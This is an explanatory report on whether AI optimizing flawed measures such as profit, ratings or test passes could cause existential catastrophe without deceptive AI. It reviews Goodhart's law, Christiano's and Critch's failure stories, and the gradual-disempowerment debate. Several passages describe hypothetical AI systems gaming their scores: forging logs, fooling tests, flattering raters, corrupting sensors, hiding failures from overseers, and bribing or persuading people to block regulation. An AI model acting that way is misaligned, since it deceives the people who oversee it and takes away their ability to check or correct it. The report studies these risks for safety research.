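# Could Optimizing Flawed Measures, Without Any Deceptive AI, Cause an Existential Catastrophe?

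## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Engineers train AI systems, and companies deploy them, to increase quantities they can measure, such as human raters' approval, clicks, profit, or the number of tests a program passes. These quantities stand in for things that people want but find much harder to measure, such as sound advice or software that works. Some researchers worry that this practice could by itself lead to human extinction, or to a permanent loss of human influence over the future, even if no AI system ever tried to deceive anyone or gain power. This worry differs from what the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, called the stereotyped image of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system takes its creators by surprise. Christiano thought that failure would probably look different. One half of his alternative is a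 slow failure in which societies get better and better at obtaining what they can measure and lose control over the rest.

One of his examples is the difference between reducing reported crime and preventing crime. A police force cannot observe all the crime in its area, but it can count the reports its officers write down, and its superiors can judge it by that count. For *Crime Recording: Making the Victim Count* (2014), HMIC, the inspectorate for police forces in England and Wales, audited a sample of 6,880 reported crimes from all 43 forces. It estimated that the police failed to record 19 percent of the crimes reported to them, more than 800,000 a year. The share was 33 percent for violence and 26 percent for sexual offences. The inspectors also reviewed 3,246 cancelled crime records and found that 664 should not have been cancelled, including more than 200 for rape. Some forces accepted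 that chasing targets had distorted recording decisions, but the inspectors attributed most of the failure to weak supervision and poor knowledge of the rules.

Recorded crime is here a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that people or machines optimize in place of the *true objective*. The true objective is what people care about, including whatever nobody has measured or written down. In this case, it is safety and justice for victims. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth lists other proxies, such as test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare and citations for good research. He also notes that proxies can differ from the true objective in different ways. A university department that counts publications leaves out whether they are original. An index may include everything that matters but give it the wrong weights. A proxy may also be entirely separate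 from the goal, and people use it because they believe the two go together.

Using proxies is still reasonable, since people often have to decide before they can measure what they value. Problems arise under *optimization pressure*, meaning how far a search, a training process or a determined manager moves outcomes away from what would otherwise have happened. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Goodhart's law*, in its popular modern form, is that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. Neither version specifies how much damage follows. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from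 a strong one, under which it is harmful. They prove that the difference depends on how often very large errors occur in the measure. A catastrophe could follow only under the strong law, because under the weak one the extra optimization is just wasted.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the standard classification. Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and they distinguish four kinds.

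*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when selecting on a proxy selects for the proxy's error as well as for the goal. In the simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so whatever scores highest probably owes its score partly to luck. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give the example of a basketball team drafted on height alone. The players will be tall, but on average less good than the general link between height and ability would predict. Every inexact measure has this effect, but it is mild. In the simple model, a higher score still means a better expected result, though the improvement is smaller than the score suggests. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* includes the objection that Goodhart's remark was never about this effect.

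In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes the world into conditions where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low beyond its design limit, so a forecaster who has learned in ordinary weather how readings relate to damage will misjudge the worst storms. Demski and Garrabrant find this variant especially frightening, because a proxy can look sound under weak optimization and then fail abruptly when optimization becomes strong.

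*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone acts to raise the proxy but the action does not advance the goal. For example, people carry umbrellas when they expect rain, but carrying one does not make it rain. A similar mistake can occur in language models, which developers often train using a reward model that predicts how people would rate an answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) describes how informative answers may tend to be long, so that a reward model learns to favour length and training then produces longer answers that are no better. An action can also change the relationship it relies on. For example, a builder who chooses sites for windmills by measured wind speed will change the wind if they build enough of them.

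*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent, whose behaviour in pursuit of its own goals breaks the link between the measure and what it is meant to track. The usual example is a story that British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and that some people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant call the episode "supposed", but it still illustrates the mechanism.

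A single measure can fail in all of these ways. Suppose a ministry promotes whichever police commander has the lowest crime count. Some of the commanders it promotes will have had low counts because they were lucky. If the ministry then demands a count near zero, that target may be lower than any honest force can reach, and counts that low reflect recording habits more than crime. Closing the desk where residents file complaints would lower the count without reducing crime. Commanders who know how the ministry chooses may start recording robberies as lost property.

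According to Demski and Garrabrant, the variants tend to appear in order as optimization increases: regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. Success against the early ones is therefore poor evidence of safety against the later ones. For example, Gao and colleagues expected no adversarial effects in their 2022 experiments because their models were too weak to carry out adversarial strategies, and they warned against extrapolating their results to models that could.

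### What "non-adversarial" means

In a follow-up essay, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim grouped the regressional, extremal and causal variants together as mistakes, caused by either optimizing too hard or understanding too little. *A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) similarly distinguishes "naive" effects, which result from honest attempts to raise the proxy, from deliberate ones.

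The two can be very hard to tell apart from outside, as a dispute over crime figures in Washington, D.C. illustrates. The city's police had adopted parts of Compstat, a New York system that uses crime data to hold commanders to account. In December 2025 the Republican-led House Oversight Committee, in *Oversight Committee Releases Bombshell Report* (2025), accused the police chief of pressing commanders to manipulate the data. The committee's Democratic staff rejected the accusation in *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025), which presents the fall in crime since 2023 as real. In July 2026 the D.C. Office of the Inspector General published *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026). It found that the department had in 2013 closed its independent unit for reviewing crime reports and never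 replaced it, and that its records system lacked basic controls over who could change an entry. Fields (2026), in *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls*, noted that the inspectors' report did not indicate fraud or intent. That is weaker evidence of innocence than it sounds, because the inspectors had chosen to examine the controls and not to duplicate other investigations. According to NOTUS's *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting*, an internal police investigation had led to the proposed firing of 13 top officials.

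A wrong count can thus come from careless recording or from officers who manage what their superiors see. *Juking the Stats* (Gibilisco and Horz, 2026) models the second possibility. In the model, an enforcer chooses how hard to work and what to report, and may misreport because others judge the enforcer by the figures. The official number can be too low or too high, depending on the circumstances.

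In the rest of this report, *non-adversarial proxy optimization* means that an AI system raises a proxy without modelling its overseers as opponents to deceive or disempower. Its overseers are the people who set its score, check its work and can correct it or switch it off. Manheim and Garrabrant define an adversary more broadly, as any agent with different goals. A program that lowers the crime count by reclassifying robberies, simply because doing so lowers the count, might be an adversary under their definition, but here it is one only if it also takes its overseers into account as people who would stop it.

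The definition is hard to apply when a search finds an evaluator's blind spots although nothing in it aims to find them. Suppose a city's software drafts public-safety bulletins and keeps whichever drafts leave residents feeling safest. After thousands of rounds, the surviving drafts might lead with arrests and omit the investigations that failed. Residents would be misled, although the software had only kept what scored well. Christiano expects a great deal of this. In his story, law enforcement optimizes for fewer complaints and a stronger sense of security, and ends up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. He writes of manipulation and deception "continuously improving by trial and error". Demski and Garrabrant give a general reason to take the possibility seriously. A large and rich enough space of options is bound to contain some that work as adversarial strategies, and a strong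 search may find them whether or not anybody wanted them.

Cases like the bulletin count here as non-adversarial as long as the misleading content survives only because it scored well. A case becomes adversarial once the system predicts that its overseers would object if they knew what it was doing, and picks its actions to keep them from finding out or intervening. Having a detailed model of its audience does not by itself make a system adversarial. A chatbot that gives the answers it has learned raters like is still non-adversarial, but one that chooses a false answer because it expects the rater to miss the error is adversarial. The difference should show when the overseers act. If the city starts to penalize omitted failures, the bulletin software will keep searching under the new score and might find another gap. An adversarial system would have had a reason to hide the omission beforehand,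 or to behave well only during tests.

This way of counting makes it easier to conclude that proxies alone could cause a catastrophe. Someone who calls every misleading output deceptive would have to exclude most of Christiano's examples, because his corporations end up manipulating their customers and his investors' advisers end up manipulating the investors. The line may also blur under strong optimization. Christiano sees no clean boundary between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that no longer pursues the proxy.

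### Catastrophe, influence-seeking and "alone"

An *existential catastrophe* is either human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) uses the phrase "extinction-level Goodhart's law" for the first kind. In Christiano's slow story, nobody has to die. People really do get richer for a while, but their reasoning competes less and less well with machine-made persuasion, their hold on power weakens, and eventually they can no longer change where their society is going. Humanity may still spread to the stars, but present human values are by then one force among many, and not an especially strong one. Such an outcome would be existential because nobody could undo it. By contrast, Washington's police went thirteen years without an independent review unit, but the lapse could be corrected, and in 2026 the department agreed to set up a replacement.

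An *influence-seeking system* is an AI system whose behaviour centres on gaining or keeping power, whether its makers designed it that way or selection produced it. Christiano compares such systems to organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Selection can produce one without malice on anyone's part, because training keeps whatever performs well on the training objective. An influence-seeking system has a reason to perform well, since good performance brings it wider use and more trust, so it may score the same as a system that simply does the job. Influence-seeking is distinct from deception, even if the two often go together. A system could gather power openly and legally, and another could fake a test result to raise its score without seeking power.

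The word "alone" can mean three things. The first is that no AI system deceives its overseers, and the second is that no AI system seeks power, secretly or openly. The third is that human conflict and misuse contribute nothing, so optimizing proxies would have to cause all the damage in a peaceful and well-meaning world. This report uses the first two meanings. Christiano's slow story has no power-seeking AI. It also has no deceptive AI, but only if deception counts as non-adversarial when it arises through trial and error and no system aims at it.

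Excluding human conflict as well would leave a scenario that hardly anyone has described. In Christiano's account, some states try to slow down, and they fall behind economically and militarily. His more sudden scenario, which involves influence-seeking systems, probably begins during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. This report therefore includes rivalry between people as a condition under which companies and governments choose their proxies and decide how hard to optimize them. But not every disaster involving AI is a proxy catastrophe. If a government starts a war for ordinary political reasons and fights it with automated weapons, the cause is the government's decision, even if engineers trained every weapon to maximize a score.

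## Stories of catastrophe from measured goals

Christiano's slow failure is one of three stories about how measured goals could end in catastrophe. He wrote another in 2021, and Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, published the third the same year. All three are fiction written to make an argument. They can help a reader judge whether a sequence of events is coherent, but they are not evidence that it will happen.

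### Getting what can be measured

Part I of *What failure looks like* begins by contrasting two tasks. The first is persuading a man named Bob to vote for a candidate named Alice. A campaigner can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and search for messages that should work. Both methods need only a result that is easy to measure and arrives soon. The second task is helping Bob decide whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. A friend who tries to help gets no score, so they cannot improve by trial and error and have to understand what they are doing and why it should help. Christiano gives other pairs, such as raising people's reported life satisfaction and actually helping them live well, or increasing someone's wealth on paper and increasing their real control over resources.

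Institutions already favor goals they can measure. Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen this tendency, because it can test an enormous number of strategies against a score and has no comparable way to improve at tasks without one. A company that uses it to raise profit will improve at that faster than citizens improve at deciding what companies should be for. Public debate could stop mattering even if nobody suppresses it. For example, legislators might start by optimizing bills to appear to address real problems, and end up weakening the public's ability to see what the problems are.

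In the story, people notice such failures and for a while fix them by improving the proxies and banning particular abuses. This stops working as the system grows more complicated, because finding a good fix becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning. People then use machine learning to find fixes, which requires another score to optimize. A regulator might train a system to propose rules that reduce the number of corporate scandals, but get rules that reduce the number discovered instead. Millions of automated systems also resist large reforms that would lower their scores.

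People may never all agree that things have gone wrong. Many sense that something has, and populist movements push for change without a clear idea of what to change. Experts disagree in good faith because machine-run institutions behave much like ordinary corporate lobbyists, and because the institutions' long-run purposes may be no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Looking prosperous is one of the goals being optimized, so people can take little reassurance from good economic figures.

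The systems in this story optimize many ordinary scores. People grow richer before they lose the ability to change course, and nobody has to die for this to happen. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Christiano said that developers could probably train systems to avoid killing people, for instance by having them choose actions whose results people would rate as acceptable on video. Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted that such a halfway state would last.

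Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, reviewed the essay and found it more compelling than most descriptions of the future but light on concrete detail. Christiano's next story is far more detailed.

### Patching the reward function

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) describes a society that keeps repairing its measures but still suffers a catastrophe. An "outer" failure is a flaw in the objective that engineers train a system on, rather than a case where the system ends up with a different objective. The systems in the story learn the objective they were trained on, which is to make things look good to human judges, including judges with better instruments and plenty of time to investigate. Christiano made society more competent than he expects it to be, the technical problem somewhat harder, and the outcome worse, and he put the story at perhaps the 10th to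 20th percentile on each count. The story is therefore more useful for testing what competent correction can achieve than as a forecast.

The story opens with an investment boom. Machine learning runs factories, warehouses and building sites, picks investments, and helps the US military decide which drones to buy and how to deploy them. People make a lot of money, but the work soon becomes too complicated for anyone to evaluate by looking at it. Engineers cannot say why one robot design is better than another, and investors cannot follow arguments that depend on strange predictions about the price of electricity. So people judge the work by whether the account balance rises, whether customers like the products, and whether American cities survive the war games. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano compares this to a breeder selecting an organism by how well it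 does, ignoring how it makes decisions.

The early failures are easy to see. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors and reports an excellent quarter despite having no revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city but make sure that communications from it still look fine. The systems' owners respond with obvious fixes. They penalize the adviser if a fraud ever comes to light, score the factory on corrected accounts, and check on the city by satellite. These fixes work. Systems learn to treat early measurements as evidence of what people will eventually conclude, and they stop doing things that would look suspicious a year later.

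The same method works on bigger threats. To guard against theft, kidnapping and extortion by otherwise untraceable drones, governments set up a regime of cameras and bookkeeping that ties every attack to someone who can be held responsible. Humans do not understand how the regime works, but they can see that they are safe. By this stage people are healthier, happier and better educated on every measure they have. They could still shut the factories down, but any country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its own systems can forecast this.

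Every fix rewards an absence of bad reports. At first, people understand the world behind the reports, so this is nearly the same as rewarding an absence of trouble. Later, machines build the sensors, the networks that carry the data and the agencies that hold everyone to account. Someone who wants to know whether a factory makes widgets or weapons has to ask another AI system, whose whole purpose is to keep trouble from arising. Watchdogs help only for a time. People can train a system to look for frightening facts, but it will always find some, and eventually people can no longer tell a real danger from an invented one. The more sceptical auditors always say there is a problem but can never demonstrate it in terms a human would understand.

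Finally, the mechanisms for detecting problems break down without any report showing it. Machines corrupt or destroy the sensors, seize the data centres, and fill the training data with reports that everything is perfect. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, and the surviving humans have no power. Cameras don't record the catastrophe because the systems would have forecast and avoided any catastrophe that cameras could show.

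Christiano's talk helps explain why many successful patches might not add up to safety. He describes a range of cheats, from flattering the person who gives the score, through writing code that fools the tests and forging logs, to compromising a server so that nobody can investigate afterwards. In the most extreme case, AI systems together disempower humanity, and nobody can ever go back and lower the score. If people catch and punish the attack on the server, training might teach the system not to cheat, or to cheat only where nobody will be able to lower its score. Both lessons fit the evidence from training, and Christiano thinks it's very unclear which one the system would learn. He also doubts that systems would progress gradually from mild cheats to severe ones, since a partial attempt that people detect earns a low score. Still, he expects that if the problem is real, clear experimental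 evidence will probably appear before a catastrophe.

This ending is a poor example of a catastrophe caused by proxies alone. A system that stops people from repairing a sensor because the repair would lower its score is treating them as opponents, which makes it adversarial in the sense defined earlier, even though it pursues only the score. The Ponzi scheme may already be adversarial, if the adviser knew the client would object and counted on it being discovered late. The long middle of the story, in which people gradually lose the means to check whether their reports match reality, does not require an adversary.

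The outcome also depends on how fast the world changes. Christiano guessed that going from a slightly weird world to runaway change would take 3 to 30 years, and he set the story near the fast end. He considers a much slower version significantly less scary, because people would have time to solve the problems as they arose. He is also a bit sceptical that a real society would be this united. In a messier version, AI systems commit fraud and theft everywhere, and the institutions that should correct them collapse much earlier.

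### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch tells a story in which the pressure comes from competition between firms. "Multipolar" means that no single AI system or country is in charge. Technology companies sell software that reads a firm's cash flows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, and firms that refuse to use it fall behind. The most automated firms also negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. Eventually, companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, together with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, form a self-sufficient network that Critch calls the *production web*. Its former workers leave with generous retirement packages, and everyone can buy its goods at very low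 prices.

Each firm runs on a large, opaque set of trained parameters that gave good business results in the early years of the software boom, and roughly speaking, it maximizes production in its own sector. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) retells the story with software that has learned to imitate human business leaders, so its objective is a blend of profit, size, market share and social status. In this version, the average quality of life also rises in almost every country for a while.

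Regulators lose track of the firms once the firms switch to digital currencies and leave no paper trail in ordinary money. Courts don't intervene, because antitrust policy is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. Even the firms' own directors cannot tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time humanity agrees that the firms' objectives conflict with its survival, the web's facilities are well defended and supply people's basic needs. The firms now have no reason to appease anyone. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which humans need and machines do not, and everybody dies. In Critch and Russell's version, escape is slightly more possible. At best, people coordinate a shutdown and then endure decades of economic dislocation and deprivation, possibly with famine.

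Critch wrote several versions to show that the details matter little. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and keep up with the firms, and regulators demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules boom until the stricter ones relax theirs or lose significance. By then a government could shut the web down only by fighting a civil war. Critch attributes all these endings to competitive pressure, which favours whatever produces faster. He calls such a pattern a *robust agent-agnostic process*, one that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Fixing a single AI system or company may therefore achieve little, and Critch recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well.

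Telling a story several ways with the same ending does not make the ending likely. The production web story also has a gap. Competition explains why firms automate and trade with each other, but not why they would use their resources against the people who own them. A firm whose software faithfully served its shareholders could automate just as fully and close deals just as quickly, and its shareholders would presumably want to survive. Critch and Russell argue that firms in a closed loop have no commercial incentive to protect human well-being. That is enough only if nothing else leads the software to protect it, or if protecting it costs so much that the firms that try go out of business. So the production web depends on a flawed objective as much as Christiano's stories do, unless owners knowingly accept the damage.

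Critch has since written, in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), that he expects between 1 and 10 percent of humans to tolerate the replacement of people by machines, and to gain power from the process until they die as well. The AI systems involved might obey these people perfectly. In that version, human choice causes much of the harm, and bad measurement is only part of the cause. The fastest of his 2021 stories, which takes little more than a year, departs from the proxy story in a different way, because its automated organizations are adversarial. They anticipate human opposition and act to prevent it, giving homeowners free cars and yachts to deter them from supporting regulation and choosing news articles that present the new economy favorably.

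Critch and Russell cite the "flash crash" of 2010 as a precedent. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, and no single company was to blame. The crash is good evidence that automated firms can together produce a result none of them intended. But people stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage, so it is not evidence that such a result would last.

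### The objection that none of this is new

Organizations pursued measurable targets long before machine learning existed. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Tobias Baumann asked why powerful AI should make this worse. He saw trouble with hard-to-measure goals as a limitation of current methods that a generally intelligent system should be able to overcome. He wrote that these problems were perennial and might get better or worse with advanced AI.

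An early case from computing gives him some support, because a powerful new optimizer was given a badly specified goal and did no harm. In the early 1950s the mathematician George Dantzig, who had invented a fast method for finding the best solution under a set of constraints, used a computer to plan his diet. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more rounds he gave up and settled for a common-sense diet.

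Christiano replied to Baumann that machine learning largely means a few techniques that either "try a bunch of things and do more of what works" or predict what will work and do that. These techniques need some measure of what works, so progress in them helps more with measurable goals than with others. An official with a crime target has the same incentive as a trained system, but can test only a few ways to meet it and may listen to a colleague who thinks the target is stupid. Christiano agreed that AI need not be biased toward measurable goals, but he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong. He added that removing the bias would in some sense require solving alignment.

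This answers Baumann's question about why things might get worse, but only for AI that engineers build in this way. Another commenter, John Maxwell, suggested applying the same method to the measures, by trying many and keeping whichever generalizes best. Somebody would still have to judge what counts as generalizing well. That is the original difficulty again, though perhaps in an easier form, since people can often recognize a bad measure even when they can't invent a good one. Dantzig's case is also less comforting than it looks, because he was free to ignore what his computer recommended. The systems in Christiano's stories act on their own plans, and their mistakes are much harder to spot than a diet that includes 500 gallons of vinegar.

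The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had the opposite complaint, that Christiano might simply be describing the present, in which algorithms were already making it much harder for civilization to pursue goals that don't give quick feedback. If so, the mechanism is real, and the open question is whether its effects can become irreversible.

The economist Robin Hanson made a more technical version of the objection in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. Economists study what happens when one party, the principal, pays another, the agent, to do something the principal cannot fully observe. The agent can often extract extra gains, known as agency rents, and the principal gets less than they wanted. Economists usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, and so in effect infinitely smart, yet the rents and losses in their models are typically modest. Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch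 who needs advisers. He thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse if the available advisers were more capable, and he suspected the reverse. Christiano's fear, as Hanson understood it, requires agents to extract so much that people end up catastrophically worse off.

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Carlier and Davidson report that Christiano told them his scenario did not need unusually high rents. He expected humans to become richer in absolute terms unless a conflict broke out, but to hold a smaller share of influence over the future. He compared this to China's rise, which he said makes Americans better off but also gives them a competitor. On this account, the main loss comes later, when AI systems use the wealth and influence they have gained. The economic models do not cover that stage. Carlier and Davidson also searched extensively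 for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, and spoke with several specialists. They found two papers.

They concluded that the literature offers little evidence for or against the scenario. That seems right, so Hanson's monarch remains an intuition about a case that economists have barely examined. Christiano also still has to show that AI systems would collect large enough rents to influence the future. Carlier and Davidson point out that competition between AI systems, which are easy to copy, could keep those rents low.

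### Five premises

The stories differ in how fast the catastrophe happens, who is to blame and how many people survive, but all depend on the same five premises.

1. *Gap*: the proxy omits something vital, and pursuing it eventually damages what it omits. All three stories need this, and Christiano's slow failure leans on it most heavily, since the distance between what people can measure and what they want is its whole source of harm.
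2. *Strength*: AI systems optimize the proxy hard enough to reach the point where the damage occurs. The story of the patched reward functions leans hardest here, because its systems have to defeat every instrument that people can devise.
3. *Reach*: optimized proxies govern so much of the economy, the state and the armed forces that their failure affects humanity as a whole. This carries most of the weight in the production web, which has to supply all its own needs before it can do without people.
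4. *Failed correction*: people do not see the problem in time, or see it and cannot act. With the patched reward functions, they can no longer see it. In the production web they see it and cannot stop the firms. The slow failure combines some of each.
5. *Permanence*: nobody can undo the result. Extinction guarantees this in the production web, and death or total disempowerment does so where the sensors fail. The slow failure is the most exposed on this point, because its people are still alive and might recover their influence.

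The premises are not independent. Stronger optimization makes failures harder to detect, and wider reach makes them harder to reverse, so anyone who estimated the five probabilities separately and multiplied them could easily get too low an estimate. The dependence can also reduce the risk. If people catch failures early and respond by delegating less, they also limit reach.

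## Gradual disempowerment: the argument and the replies

Critch's production web does not explain why automated firms would stop serving their owners. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues proposed a general answer in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well largely because they could not run without them. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to pass them on. If AI could fill all these roles better and more cheaply, institutions could grow without people, and the pressure to grow would no longer push them to protect people.

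*Gradual disempowerment* is a step-by-step loss of human influence. It could happen without a sudden jump in what AI can do and without AI systems conspiring to take power. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become permanent and plausibly lead to extinction. They also think it could happen even if every AI system did what its designers intended.

### Economy, state and culture

Most people get their economic influence from their work. Wages let them decide, as customers, what firms produce, and employers have a reason to keep them healthy and trained. A manager who keeps human staff after machines become cheaper will have higher costs than competitors and tend to lose business to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on decision-makers in government and the arts, and expect those who resist to lose their places to those who don't.

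David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the six authors, made the argument about the state in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He said Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them. Countries that educated people and gave them political power got better armies and more productive economies. A state funded by taxes from AI companies would lose this motive. Duvenaud also expects protest to become a bigger problem for governments once 30 or 40 percent of people have nothing else to do. He thinks governments would respond by restricting freedoms that a working population used to need.

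Countries that depend on oil revenue provide some evidence for this. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares an AI-funded government with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have long shared oil income with citizens through public jobs and subsidies while giving them little say in government. These two countries are better examples of people losing influence than income. Norway is a counterexample, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although the Norwegian state still needs its workers. Pensioners are another counterexample, since rich democracies spend heavily on them even though they have stopped working. But pensioners can vote, and they have children and grandchildren whom the economy does need.

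The cultural part of the argument is the most original. Until now, beliefs that ruined the people who held them would eventually have left too few people to spread them. This limit weakens if machines can produce and spread ideas, and increasingly exchange them with each other. For example, an ideology that welcomed human extinction would no longer leave the economy short of workers.

Losses in one domain also weaken the defences in the others. Suppose voters push for laws to protect jobs. Companies that have already automated are richer than the rest and can spend some of the money on lobbying and persuading the public that automation is good. Legislators weaken the law, more firms automate, and the state collects more of its revenue from AI companies. Officials then have less reason to listen when voters try again.

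The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agreed with nearly all of this but thought it gave existing institutions too much credit. He wrote that they often serve people badly and succeed because there is so much surplus that even a terrible job is good enough. If he is right, institutions can decline further before people suffer, but people already depend on institutions that were never very responsive to them.

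### Relative and absolute loss

People suffer a *relative* loss when they control a shrinking share of what happens, even if they are richer than before, and an *absolute* loss when they can no longer secure what they need. Duvenaud expects the relative loss to come first and told Wiblin it might feel very good. Almost every good and service would become cheaper, and people could live for a long time in luxury apartments while the machine economy kept doubling. The danger would come when some basic resource, such as land or energy, became scarce.

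When the supply of a good is fixed, as with land, and its price rises with the size of the economy, a smaller share of income eventually buys less of it. Suppose the economy and land rents grow a hundredfold while a family's income grows only tenfold. The family can buy far more of anything that machines make cheaply, but only a tenth as much land as before. Duvenaud imagines a family on a single acre, whom the rest of society comes to regard as criminally decadent because the same resources could run millions of digital minds.

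Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, finds it hard to believe that people would starve. In an exchange about the paper, he put the cost of feeding everyone at around 1 percent of world output and expected this share to fall as output grew. Another participant objected that being fed is a low standard, and that living as comfortably as people do now takes nearly all of today's output. This objection weakens as the economy grows, since today's entire output would be 1 percent of an economy a hundred times larger. Such an economy could easily afford to keep people comfortable, except perhaps in land, but it is harder to say whether anyone with the power to do so would choose to.

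A relative loss can be serious without being existential. Duvenaud's own example is the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. As far as he understands, it ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms in a much richer country. Its members survived, and most remained comfortable. Under the stricter test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people who are still alive are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over where civilization is going and have permanently lost every realistic means of regaining it.

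### Profit, growth and state power as proxies

In Christiano's story of the patched reward functions, the trouble starts with the objective on which engineers train each system. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues does not require a flawed training objective. An accountant's AI may keep honest books, a general's AI may plan exactly the campaign the general wants, and both may stop when told to. The proxies in this argument are profit, economic growth and state power, which institutions pursued long before they had computers. These went together with human welfare, to the extent that they did, because firms needed living, skilled and cooperative people to make a profit, and states needed them to be strong.

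Gradual disempowerment would be an extremal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, in which the world moves outside the conditions where the proxy and the goal were linked. No single system has to optimize very hard, because much of the optimization comes from competition, as firms and governments that raise the proxy faster displace the others. Of the five premises, the argument relies mainly on reach and failed correction. It assumes that AI replaces people nearly everywhere, and it explains the failure of correction by the three domains' dependence on each other.

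This makes the account a good candidate for a catastrophe with no deceptive or power-seeking AI. But human decisions also play a large part in it. A company that tells an obedient system to mislead voters, for example, is misusing it. The version driven most purely by optimizing a proxy would be one in which everyone just uses the tool that brings the best quarterly results, and nobody intends or foresees the combined effect.

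### Who owns the machines

Tom Davidson, who reviewed the economic models of principals and agents with Carlier, gave the most detailed criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Starting with the economy, he agreed that people will stop earning wages, but argued that some will still own capital, which AI can invest for them. If AI systems receive no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do receive wages, competition may push the wages down to the cost of running the systems, since it's easy to make more copies, and the systems will have nothing left to save. If they earn more than that, people can tax them at over 50 percent. Davidson thought this pointed to a severe concentration of wealth among humans, but not to humanity as a whole losing its wealth. He also saw no reason why competition would lead to AI systems owning capital, since a person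 can let an AI make money for them without any oversight and still keep the proceeds.

Kulveit replied to Davidson that it is hard to hold a fixed share of an economy during radical change. An index fund buys a slice of existing, publicly traded companies, but much of the new wealth may arise elsewhere. A commenter answering on Kulveit's behalf added that most Americans and Canadians at that time had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advisers were. But another commenter observed that the rules that shut out most people would shut out AI systems at least as firmly. On that view, the winners are the people legally allowed to invest early, so wealth is again concentrated among humans.

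Kulveit's second point was that ownership and taxation both depend on the state. Davidson asked why they would depend on it more than they do today, when the state already enforces every property right. The answer on Kulveit's behalf was that people who can work survive losing their savings, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. So a population living entirely on dividends or benefits has much more to lose from a single bad decision by its government. This seems right, and it makes the economic argument depend largely on politics.

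Two policy papers show how much depends on whether the state's motives change along with its revenue. *How to Count AIs* (2026) grants that successful AI-run corporations would accumulate resources, but replies that governments could redistribute the gains and that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It does not seriously consider that the state's motives might change. *Position* does, and argues that legislators have to pass a tax on AI before governments lose their incentive to do so.

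Davidson claimed that AI wages would fall to the cost of running the AIs. One critic replied that by the same logic no corporation could grow, since competition would reduce its revenue to its expenses. In practice, some firms earn more than they spend, invest the difference, and gain lasting advantages from their size. Davidson accepted that AI wages would probably stay somewhat above this minimum, as human wages have throughout history, but expected them to come close.

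### Who shapes demand

On culture, Davidson accepted that AI will probably produce most of what people read and watch, but he argued that people will decide what sells if they have most of the money. He also argued that people who fall for content that exploits their weaknesses will visibly do badly and lose status. Others will then copy the people who choose better content and do well.

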